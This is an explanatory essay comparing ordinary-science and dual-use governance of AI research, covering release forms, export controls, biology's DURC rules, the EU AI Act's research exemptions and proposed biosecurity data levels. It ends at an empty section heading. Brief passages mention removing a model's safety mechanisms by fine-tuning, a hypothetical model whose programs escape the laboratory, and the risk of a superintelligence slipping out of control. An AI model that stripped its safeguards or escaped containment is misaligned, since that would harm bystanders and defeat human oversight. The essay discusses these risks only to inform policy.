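# Whether AI research should be governed like ordinary science or like dual-use technology

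## What AI research produces, and the two sets of rules it could fall under

The governance of AI research is the set of rules and customs that determine who may do the research, under what conditions, and who may have the results. Most of the field works like ordinary science, in which researchers publish by default and answer mainly to their peers and funders. Governments screen, license or withhold work in nuclear technology and parts of biology, which is usually called dual-use technology because the same knowledge can be useful or do serious harm. Since at least 2019, researchers and companies have argued over which treatment AI should get. Some want to keep it open. A second group would review a short list of hazardous projects, as biology does, and a third would restrict the most capable systems, as states restricted nuclear weapons research. A fourth group worries less about publication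 than about experiments that could do damage while they run.

A university team might find a way to train capable models that matches the results of a much larger training run at a tenth of the cost. The team would then have a paper explaining the method, code that implements it, a dataset assembled for the project, a trained model, and an online service where anyone can query the model. Even if nobody on the team intends harm, the method would help a group that wants to write malicious software as much as it would help a hospital with a small budget.

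The team does not have to release everything on the same day, and developers often don't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of what a developer gains by holding a system back, compares the dates of five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing it. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss could be downloaded the day they were announced. The Chinese company Moonshot opened online access to its Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the model for download eleven days later. Five cases are too few to establish how common each pattern is, but they show that a developer can decide about each output separately.

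### Six things called AI research

The phrase "AI research" can refer to published ideas, code, data, model weights, remote access to a model, or running the experiment. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, divide an AI system along similar lines and distinguish release from access, since a component can be available to everyone but usable by very few. The six differ in whether anyone can undo a release and in who could be harmed.

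Nobody can take back an idea once it is published, but readers need skill, machines and money to use it. For this reason, Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, call a theoretical paper less "misuse ready" than a mature software package. Any harm comes later, through other people's work. Even so, the idea may well be the team's most consequential output, since a cheaper training method lowers the cost of every later model that uses it, including models built by other people.

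Code is closer to practical use. Once other people have copied it, deleting the original does not remove their copies. But Solaiman and colleagues point out that code which depends on libraries held by a single organisation is largely unrunnable for everyone else, which blocks honest reproduction as well as misuse.

Sharing data can also harm the people it describes. If the team's dataset contains medical records or private messages, a leak harms those people regardless of what anyone later trains on it, and recalling the dataset won't make the records private again. A custodian can avoid this problem by keeping the data in place and offering structured access, in which chosen or identified users work with the data subject to conditions and never receive a copy.

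Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues for keeping the most capable systems closed, notes that a developer running a model on its own machines can monitor use, limit it, spot odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. The new holder can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new material) and remove its safety mechanisms by doing so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of risk after a weight release as international and irreversible, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. The same access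 also has benefits, as *MAIAM* acknowledges, because outsiders can audit an open-weight model, adapt it to neglected languages and run it privately.

Hardware limits who can use the weights. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running the largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. Small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which developers train to imitate the bigger model, can run on a personal computer. Far more people may therefore be able to misuse one release than another, even though neither can be recalled.

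Remote access is the only form of release that a developer can end. The model stays on the developer's machines and users send it questions, so the developer can monitor how people use it and cut off a user's access. Users keep the answers they have already received. A well-made interface also draws in people without technical training, including malicious users, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

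The experiment itself can cause harm without any release. Suppose the team lets its model write and run programs, and one of those programs reaches a computer outside the laboratory. This harms a bystander before anyone has written a paper, so withholding the results would not have helped. Containment, the physical and technical barriers that keep a dangerous experiment from affecting the outside world, might have. The team can stop the run but may be unable to repair the damage.

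### The rules of ordinary science

The National Academies' 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* credited much of the speed of modern biology to a culture in which scientists share knowledge and materials and move freely between universities, government agencies and companies. AI researchers hold strongly to that culture. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) cite the backlash when a new machine-intelligence journal launched behind a paywall, and the growing number of conferences that demanded code and data along with papers. They also observe that practice falls short of the ideal. Few laboratories publish a fully working system, and Google stated in 2019 that it reviews its research for possible abuse before sharing it, whereas ordinary science leaves the decision to share to the people who did the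 work.

Ordinary science has its own checks. Peer reviewers assess whether a claim is sound, but they seldom have a duty to consider who might misuse it. bioRxiv and medRxiv, the servers where biology and medical researchers post papers before peer review, screen submissions for material that poses a biosecurity or health risk. Righetti and Boulanin report no such screening at arXiv, the server that AI researchers use. Funders also set conditions, and some ask applicants to identify the possible downstream consequences of a project.

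In biomedical and behavioural research, an institutional review board conducts an ethics review before the work starts to decide whether a proposal puts human subjects at risk. A team that recruits no participants and uses no personal data may never go before such a board, however powerful its model.

Otherwise, ordinary science relies on laws that regulate how its results are used. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) give the example of the kitchen knife, which is the weapon in at least half of knife crimes. They say it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. Courts hold the person who used the knife responsible, and a legal system that treats AI research as ordinary science does much the same with a fraudster who used a published model.

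### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Part of the confusion in this debate arises because "dual-use" has two senses. In export-control law, the distinction is between civil and military uses. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as uses in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. (The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, which also cover some purely civilian goods.) The European Union's definition is similar and explicitly includes software and technology.

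This sense comes from arms control. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) trace the exact term back no further than 1993, to a passage about weapons of mass destruction whose authors seem to have taken the idea for granted. Righetti and Boulanin credit the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment with coining it in the 1990s. Grinbaum and Adomaitis date the underlying worry earlier, to the Manhattan Project, which led to both nuclear power and the atomic bomb.

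The other sense of "dual use" separates benefit from harm, and it took hold in the life sciences. The National Academies described a dilemma in which techniques that serve human health could also be used for bioterrorism. In this sense, it doesn't matter whether the person who misuses the work is military or civilian. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined dual use research as legitimate research whose products can be used for benevolent or harmful purposes, and it cautioned readers against inferring from the term which export rules apply. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* describes a similar recent shift in writing on AI, from the civil-military framing towards talk of beneficial and harmful purposes.

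The two senses of "dual-use" overlap but are not the same. Export officials count a navigation chip that fits both a delivery drone and a missile as dual-use, even if nobody ever misuses it. A model that writes convincing scam letters is dual-use in the biologists' sense, though it may have no military value.

Read broadly, the second sense covers almost everything, even kitchen knives, so biology needed a narrower category. Dual-use research of concern, or DURC, is the small part of research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Under the 2024 policy, experts had to be able to reasonably anticipate that the work would yield knowledge, products or technologies that, with little or no modification, could pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. "Reasonably anticipate" meant a non-trivial likelihood, more than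 a technical possibility but less than certainty. In its main category, the policy also required both a listed pathogen or toxin and one of nine listed experimental outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily.

U.S. policy has since adopted a different term. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaced the 2024 policy and regulates "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. DURC remains the common term in the literature, including in proposals to extend the idea to AI.

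### The rules for dual-use technology

Export control starts from a list of items. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* gives the ten broad categories of the U.S. Commerce Control List, which run from nuclear items through electronics, computers and information security to propulsion systems. Exporting a listed item may require a licence. In the European Union, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, an applicant must tell the authorities who will use the item, where and for what, and keep records for five years. Unlisted items also need authorisation if they are meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. EU law counts researchers as exporters and sending a file electronically as an export. American law goes further and treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export".

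Biology's rules apply earlier, to the research itself. Under the 2026 policy, a lead researcher must state in writing, before submitting a proposal for federal funding, whether the work is or might become dangerous gain-of-function research. Federal agencies may not fund work that already qualifies. If the work might become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher and a panel at the institution write a risk assessment, and an independent body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. Funders also vet the people involved. Proposals name the key personnel and their affiliations, and agencies refuse to fund research that involves countries or institutions on a list of concern.

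Controls on publication are fairly light. In prepublication review, the researchers' institution, a journal or a government checks results for possible harm before they appear. The 2026 policy only suggests that editors consider stricter review for sensitive manuscripts, although a funded project's risk plan can include telling the journal in advance. The previous policy named free and open communication as a continuing goal. The strictest control is full secrecy, in which the state classifies a result and only people with security clearance may read it.

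### The two sets of rules applied

The table shows what each set of rules would require for each research output. The right-hand column is partly hypothetical because it applies to AI what export offices and biology reviewers require in other fields.

| Output | Ordinary science | Dual-use technology |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Authors publish when they choose; peer reviewers judge soundness | A reviewer checks the text for possible harm first and may ask for cuts, delay or secrecy |
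| Code | Authors share it, often because a conference or funder asks | If the code is on a control list, authors need a licence to send it abroad |
| Data | Ethics boards and privacy law protect the people described; authors share the rest | The custodian vets users and gives structured access |
| Model weights | The developer decides whether to post them | The developer secures them and needs permission for a transfer; open posting may be ruled out |
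| Remote access | The provider sets terms of use; the law punishes users who commit crimes | The provider checks who and where users are, and refuses some of them |
| The experiment | An ethics board reviews it if people take part; otherwise the team simply starts | The lead researcher declares the risk beforehand; reviewers may require containment or refuse approval |

Under the rules for ordinary science, the team with the cheaper training method can post its paper as soon as it is ready and release the code, data and weights the same day. An ethics board reviews the project beforehand only if the data or tests involve people. If a criminal later uses the model to defraud pensioners, the police pursue the criminal rather than the researchers.

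Under dual-use rules, the lead researcher starts the project by declaring on a form whether the method could help someone do serious harm. If it might, the team waits while outsiders assess the risk. A doctoral student from abroad may need a licence to work on controlled code. The paper might omit the details that make the method work, and the weights would probably not be released, so people could use the model only through the online service.

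In the United States today, the rules in the left-hand column would mostly apply to the team. The 2026 biology policy covers only the life sciences, and even there it does not prohibit purely computational work unless a country or institution of concern is involved. Export law also has a large exception for universities, the fundamental research exclusion, which keeps research meant for open publication outside dual-use controls.

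A team could also combine the two sets of rules. One technical developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing a system in stages, with the paper and general design first, then online access, then the weights and safeguards. That order makes sense for many models because it delays the release of the weights, which can't be recalled once downloaded. It suits our team badly because the paper can't be recalled either, and if the hazard lies in the cheap method, the staged plan publishes that method first.

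Calling AI "dual-use" does not settle which set of rules applies. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that the label only describes possible applications and gives no guidance on what anyone should do about them. Once a regulator adopts the label, however, it determines who must prove what, and when. In ordinary science, the burden falls on the critic who wants a paper held back, and who usually learns of it only after publication. Dual-use rules put the burden on the researcher, before the work is funded or released. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy calls for a written declaration even from biologists whose work is harmless. The review body can audit up to a quarter of these negative declarations each year, and a deliberately false one can bring up to five years without federal life-sciences funding. The team with the cheaper training method could not prove that its paper is safe, nor could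 a critic prove that it is dangerous, because neither knows who will read it, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will probably lose.

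## The case for governing AI research as ordinary science

People who want AI research treated as ordinary science would have researchers publish by default and place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to hold a paper back. Governments would regulate products and what people do with them. The fullest statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and argue that AI will probably change society over decades and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies.

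Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new AI methods from the products that use them and from the spread of those products. They think most benefits and risks arise in the later stages, so they want regulators to concentrate there. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic. It appeared accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which would not be available when a hospital needed the prediction. Someone could find this mistake by testing the tool on a ward, but not by reviewing research papers on prediction methods.

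Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the self-driving car. American regulators set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke a company's licence. Cruise, which had a worse safety record than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a car crash, but researchers still disagree about which harms come from the algorithms that choose which posts people see. Regulators have been slow to act. Regulating use seems to work best when someone can connect the harm to a product.

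The position leaves room for a good deal of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis and support transparency requirements for developers. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Critics have attacked the forecast behind the essay. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, AI may not be continuous with earlier technologies. It grants that the policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. Four arguments for those conclusions do not depend much on the forecast.

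### Knowledge accumulates through sharing

Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, argues for open research by pointing to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it freely, and the whole industry built on it, including companies that now restrict access to their work. The general argument assumes that researchers advance mainly by using each other's results and that nobody can predict who will make the best use of a new result. If both are true, a rule that withholds results by default will prevent an unknown number of discoveries.

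*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from papers to the weights of foundation models, which are large general models that other people adapt to their own purposes. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally. Companies also retire the models on their online services, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. Some research is impossible with a closed model's safety measures in place. For example, one group used models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including how they abuse each other.

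History is better evidence for publishing ideas than for releasing weights, because what Google gave away was a paper. Kapoor and colleagues concede that weights alone are not enough for much scientific work. A researcher needs the training data to find out whether a model's biases come from that data, or whether the model had already seen the questions in a test, and most developers of open-weight models do not release it.

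A harder problem is that malicious readers can build on published work too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that withholding research would achieve little, because many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods, so the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. This reply is in tension with the case for open publication, because if one more paper gives attackers almost nothing new, it may not give honest researchers much either. Supporters can resolve this only by showing that honest readers gain more than attackers do, which depends on the evidence for each kind of research.

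### Outsiders must be able to check companies' claims

Companies profit when people believe their claims about what their models can do and how safe they are. Only an independent person with enough access to the model can test such claims, so some people outside the company need access. Kapoor and colleagues add that outsiders, especially those from the groups harmed, have often found faults that developers of digital technology missed. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that if only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research requires.

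The dispute over GPT-2 shows that a claim of danger also needs checking. OpenAI held back the full model in 2019, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Whittlestone and Ovadya report that some researchers supported the decision, while the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to get publicity. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right without access to the model.

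The argument shows that outsiders need access, but not that everybody should have the weights. A company could give structured access to a few auditors. The usual objection is that the company would then choose its own auditors and could shut them out after a bad report, but a law could take that choice away from the company without requiring it to release the weights. As Kapoor and colleagues note, open weights make outside evaluation possible but don't guarantee it, and they don't reveal the training data or how people later use the model.

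AI is also making peer reviewers' job harder. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that AI systems can write plausible manuscripts faster than people can evaluate them. False results then enter the literature, and developers train later models on them. Jimenez and colleagues are enthusiastic about AI in science, and some of them built a system that does research. They conclude that scientific institutions should govern AI but need reform first, including much more effort on verification.

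### Restriction concentrates power

If the law allows only a few organisations to build or hold capable models, those organisations decide what everyone else can do with the models. Such control over a technology with so many uses is itself dangerous, even when its holders mean well. A government should weigh this danger against the harm a restriction would prevent. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, while people who download an open-weight model can change this for their own purposes.

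Whittlestone and Ovadya noted in 2019 that laboratories might use fear of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Ng made a similar accusation in 2026, after Anthropic limited the help its newest model would give to people developing other AI models.

Concentration also creates a technical risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one flaw exposed a great many computers because they all ran the same software. If thousands of applications depend on one AI model, a weakness in it could affect them all.

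*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two authors published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops the political side of the argument. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The essay accepts that such a measure can be right but argues that it needs a stronger justification. It also argues that governments probably could not stop at a modest restriction. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, officials would have to restrict open-weight models, then remote access to capable models, and might soon be deciding which research people can share.

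A policy that relies on scarcity can also fail suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could cause instability if a country had invested in little besides that policy. Our university team has made such a breakthrough. If the team kept its method secret, the policy would last only until someone else found the method.

Openness doesn't necessarily spread power very widely. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so the public depends on their willingness to release one, and the cost of hardware limits who can run it. Wider access also gives power to criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge an even greater risk, which is that the open releases they favour could make a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) harder to control. They see an unavoidable conflict between reducing that risk and preventing the concentration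 of power. They choose openness because they consider the superintelligence risk speculative and the abuse of concentrated power much more likely. Someone who judges those likelihoods the other way round can accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

### A general method has no harmful use specific enough to list

A general AI method does not fit a list like the ones in biology's rules, because other people decide later how to use it. If reviewers cannot name the harmful use, they have to stop almost all research or almost none. Supporters conclude that intervention should target the use itself, where the harm is specific.

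Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password. The criminal might use AI to read public profiles, pick out employees of a large company and write each of them a convincing email. Each task is innocent by itself. A model cannot determine whether a request for a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, and the researcher who improved the model years earlier had even less information. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training all work on the attack itself, whichever model wrote the message.

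The argument is convincing for a training method as general as our team's, but much weaker for specialised work. If a group assembles a dataset of working software attacks and trains a model to produce more of them, a reviewer can easily name the harmful use. Whittlestone and Ovadya accept that generality makes early risk assessment hard, but still think such assessment could identify some research that is not worth pursuing. So the argument is a reason to keep any list short, but not to leave it empty.

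Kapoor and colleagues offer a different test for weights. They ask for the marginal risk of a release, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting held at Columbia University, sets out the six steps of their method:

1. Specify the threat, including who would do what to whom.
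2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the additional risk from releasing the weights.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that additional risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An analyst applying the method to phishing would start by noting that criminals already write phishing emails and that filters already catch many of them. The release would matter only to the extent that it helped more of these emails get past the filters.

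In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most did not clearly establish any marginal risk. This finding concerned the quality of the research, and the models studied were far less capable than those of 2026. The team expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Its 25 members include employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which release or host open models, although most of the others work at universities or non-profit organisations.

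One weakness of the test is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of models could each add a little risk and together add a lot. A regulator could correct for this by fixing the baseline at a particular date. The test also provides no rule for cases where evidence is missing, as it was for most of the seven kinds of misuse, so supporters of openness would publish in those cases and their opponents would wait.

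### The research exclusion in EU law

The European Union has written part of this position into its AI Act. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone built them and brought them into use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. According to Recital 25, the reason is that the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. Article 3(63) also leaves models used for research, development or prototyping out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model until they reach the market.

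The exemption in Article 2(6) is narrow because the word "sole" excludes any model that also serves a purpose other than science. A commercial chatbot does not become exempt when a chemist uses it in the laboratory, because any other system remains subject to the Act even when people use it for research, according to AI Act Explorer's text of the same recital. The exemption for earlier development ends when the developer places the system on the market or puts it into service.

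Academics can cross that line without noticing. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) explains that a model becomes an AI system once someone adds components such as a user interface, and that a website demo can count as one. Our team might come under the Act because of its online service, but not because of its paper.

Duties for the most capable models begin during development. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The accompanying Code of Practice describes this as work for the model's entire life, including before release. A company that plans to sell a model therefore cannot treat all work before launch as exempt research.

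Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) treats the question as open but argues that the Act probably covers most such models, since a company that builds a model into a working system for its own staff has put that system into service. However, Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that neither support a product for outsiders nor affect people's rights.

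The answer depends partly on what counts as science, which the Act doesn't define. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year, and product research means development of a product or process. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be science, while work on the training process that makes models more capable would be product research.

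On this reading, our university team's cheaper training method might be product research, even though academics developed it and published it openly. Pistillo recognizes that science and product research are hard to separate, since particle physics is plainly science despite its enormous scale, EU data-protection law counts privately funded work as scientific research, and a general result can end up in next year's product. The team could still publish freely, because these provisions apply to systems and models and do not require anyone to submit a paper for approval.

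### Whether secret company research is ordinary science

Much of the most advanced AI research now takes place inside companies that do not publish it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that researchers commonly assume companies' best models at any time are internal. Companies also use these internal models to help build the next ones.

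Research that companies keep secret lacks the features that justify leaving ordinary science alone. Other researchers cannot build on a method they have never seen, and peer reviewers cannot find its errors. The need for checking therefore counts against giving these companies the same freedom, and so does the concern about power, since they hold knowledge that others lack. If governments gave secret research the same freedom as published research, companies would avoid official oversight without accepting scrutiny by their peers.

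A supporter could answer that industrial research has always been secret and that governments deal with it by regulating the product. Drug companies, for example, do not publish everything. Narayanan and Kapoor would go further by requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent and report incidents, and by protecting whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. These measures would make company research easier to check. But product rules barely apply when a company uses a dangerous model only internally and never sells it. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, as Pistillo describes it, covers this case by requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

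The case for ordinary-science rules is therefore strongest for universities and companies that publish, and it offers little reason to exempt a secret frontier project from stricter rules. Supporters can concede this and keep all four of their arguments, but those arguments would then no longer cover much of the research that most worries their opponents.

### Whether rules on use can reach a release that nobody can recall

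The police can pursue a criminal who defrauds pensioners with a downloaded model, but they must first find the person, perhaps in another country. The developer may be unable to help, because it cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. Kapoor and colleagues concede that licence terms are also hard to enforce and that malicious users can ignore them. Imperfect enforcement may be tolerable for fraud, as it already is with other tools, but punishment after an attack that killed thousands of people would be a poor substitute for preventing it.

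Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on punishment but mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These defences would work equally well against someone who used an open model, a stolen one or no model at all, and they would not require anyone to recall a model.

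However, defences have to be in place before an attack, and many are not. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that the American government has done little to change this. They expect a rough transition and accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier, so a restriction would gain a few months.

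Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that trying to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities would be draconian and would fail, but she objects that many supporters of open models end their argument there, leaving the danger unsolved. She proposes using the months between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, would permit openness where developers and governments can manage the risk, and warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor and respond to misuse. Jimenez and colleagues want to keep AI within scientific institutions, but they call for evaluation before deployment and limits on dangerous capabilities when AI agents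 have access to chemistry, biology or hacking tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way towards these views. They consider voluntary evaluation before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time if done well. They also advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. But a change of course could affect only later releases, so any warning would have to come before a model's weights were released. Someone would therefore need to test the most capable models first, even if the papers about them appeared without delay.

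## The case for reviewing a short list of AI research as dual-use biology is reviewed

Even supporters of openness can name projects with an obvious harmful use, such as a model trained to produce software attacks. A middle position would leave most AI research open but send a few such kinds of work, defined in advance, to a reviewer before researchers start or share it. The reviewer would approve many of these projects unchanged, but might require other teams to drop some training data or offer their results through structured access.

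Supporters borrow the method from biology, and their most detailed proposals concern AI used in biology. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, gives some reason to think the list could be short. Discussions at the workshop suggested that most computational biology raises little concern and that only a small part clearly counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC). Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press offered the motto "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which researchers already apply to data about human subjects. Few people would object to that motto, but deciding which research belongs on the list is harder.

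### Biology's categories applied to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis tried to write a short list of this kind for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They looked for an equivalent of each of the seven categories of worrying research that the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity set out in 2007.

| Biology's category: research that... | Equivalent for language models |
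|---|---|
| makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Models can write persuasive disinformation, create deepfakes and strengthen cyberattacks |
| disrupts immunity or weakens a vaccine without a medical or agricultural reason | Models improve faster than defences such as fact-checking, and can slip errors into code, legal texts or medical statements |
| makes an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Models behave in ways that are hard to predict or detect, and developers release them without enough protection against copying |
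| makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Models can disguise malicious code and produce harmful text faster than people can control it |
| changes which species an agent can infect | Cheap models let more people carry out attacks such as targeted phishing |
| makes a population more susceptible | People and professions come to depend on models, so abuse does more damage |
| creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models develop unexpected abilities that lead to new harms, or automate known attacks |

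Some of these comparisons are close. A model that defeats fact-checking weakens a defence, much as a virus that escapes a vaccine does. Others compare different things. The biological category about species concerns who can become a victim, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis apply it to who can become an attacker. Growing dependence on AI is a fact about society, so a reviewer would have trouble finding it in a research proposal.

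The biology categories describe the result of an experiment, so a reviewer can ask whether a particular project is likely to produce it. The 2024 American policy narrowed the scope further by requiring that research in its main category also involve a listed pathogen or toxin. The version for language models has no second list, so almost any powerful model fits several categories. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this and conclude that powerful generative AI research in general should count as dual-use research of concern (DURC), which would cover far more research than a short list would.

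Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to prohibit the research, and they think voluntary commitments by companies might be enough. They see much of the label's value as political, because it would show that governments take the technology seriously. They first recommend that developers run standard tests for deliberate abuse, that independent testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and that the results be published alongside the model. They also warn developers against filtering so strictly that a model's language becomes bland.

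They recognise that biology's method may not work well for AI research. Governments enforce the rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) mainly through research funding, which gives them little influence over language models because private companies pay for most of the work. The biology guidelines also asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", and few scientists could use that to make a decision about an experiment.

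### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

A list is easier to write for biological AI models, which are trained on DNA sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers build many of these models for a single purpose known from the start. One team, for example, built a model to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system. A reviewer reading the proposal could have seen both the medical value and the danger.

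In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling the data that such models learn from. They reason that computing power and code are widely available, while good laboratory data on pathogens takes money and expertise to produce. As evidence, they cite two models, ESM3 for proteins and Evo 2 for genomes, whose developers left out data on certain viruses. Both models then did worse on tests involving viruses. Some of Bloomfield's team later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect people, and its performance on such viruses improved.

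These experiments support the claim that data matters, but they also show that the effect of leaving data out may not last if outsiders can download both the model and the missing data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to restrict the data itself, before AI developers can get it. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could probably learn from it. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

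| Level | Data | Access control | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access | Logs of who used what, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual behaviour |
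| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families able to cause pandemics in animals | Accreditation of the user's identity | The above, plus hardware keys and hidden watermarks that trace a leak |
| BDL-3 | Data on how easily viruses spread, how ill they make people and how they resist immunity or treatment, for families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use | The above, inside a trusted research environment, plus decoy records that reveal intruders |
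| BDL-4 | Data on virus variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural forms, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening of the user beforehand | The above, plus facial recognition and a record of where the data came from |

A trusted research environment is a secure computer system where researchers run their own programs on the data held there and take away only results that someone has checked. The OpenSAFELY platform already does this for health records in England. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also keep the trained model's weights inside the environment. They acknowledge that the health platforms have not handled large AI training runs, and they want Congress to fund an environment that can, so that small laboratories can comply.

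The order of the levels depends on an assumption that Bloomfield and colleagues say still needs testing. They assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for building dangerous capabilities, because genetic sequences alone reveal too little about how an infection unfolds. But several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If later models can infer the most dangerous traits the same way, the strictest controls will be on the wrong data, since ordinary viral sequences are at BDL-1.

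The scheme would also cover only newly created data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or whether custodians would have to manage data from much more of biology. Another gap is that companies and states may hold their own datasets, which outsiders cannot easily evaluate, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out.

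Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly then greatly benefits public health. Somebody would have to decide this within days. The same data could also be unusually useful to an attacker during an outbreak, so officials would need to settle in advance who decides and on what grounds.

### Protections for researchers

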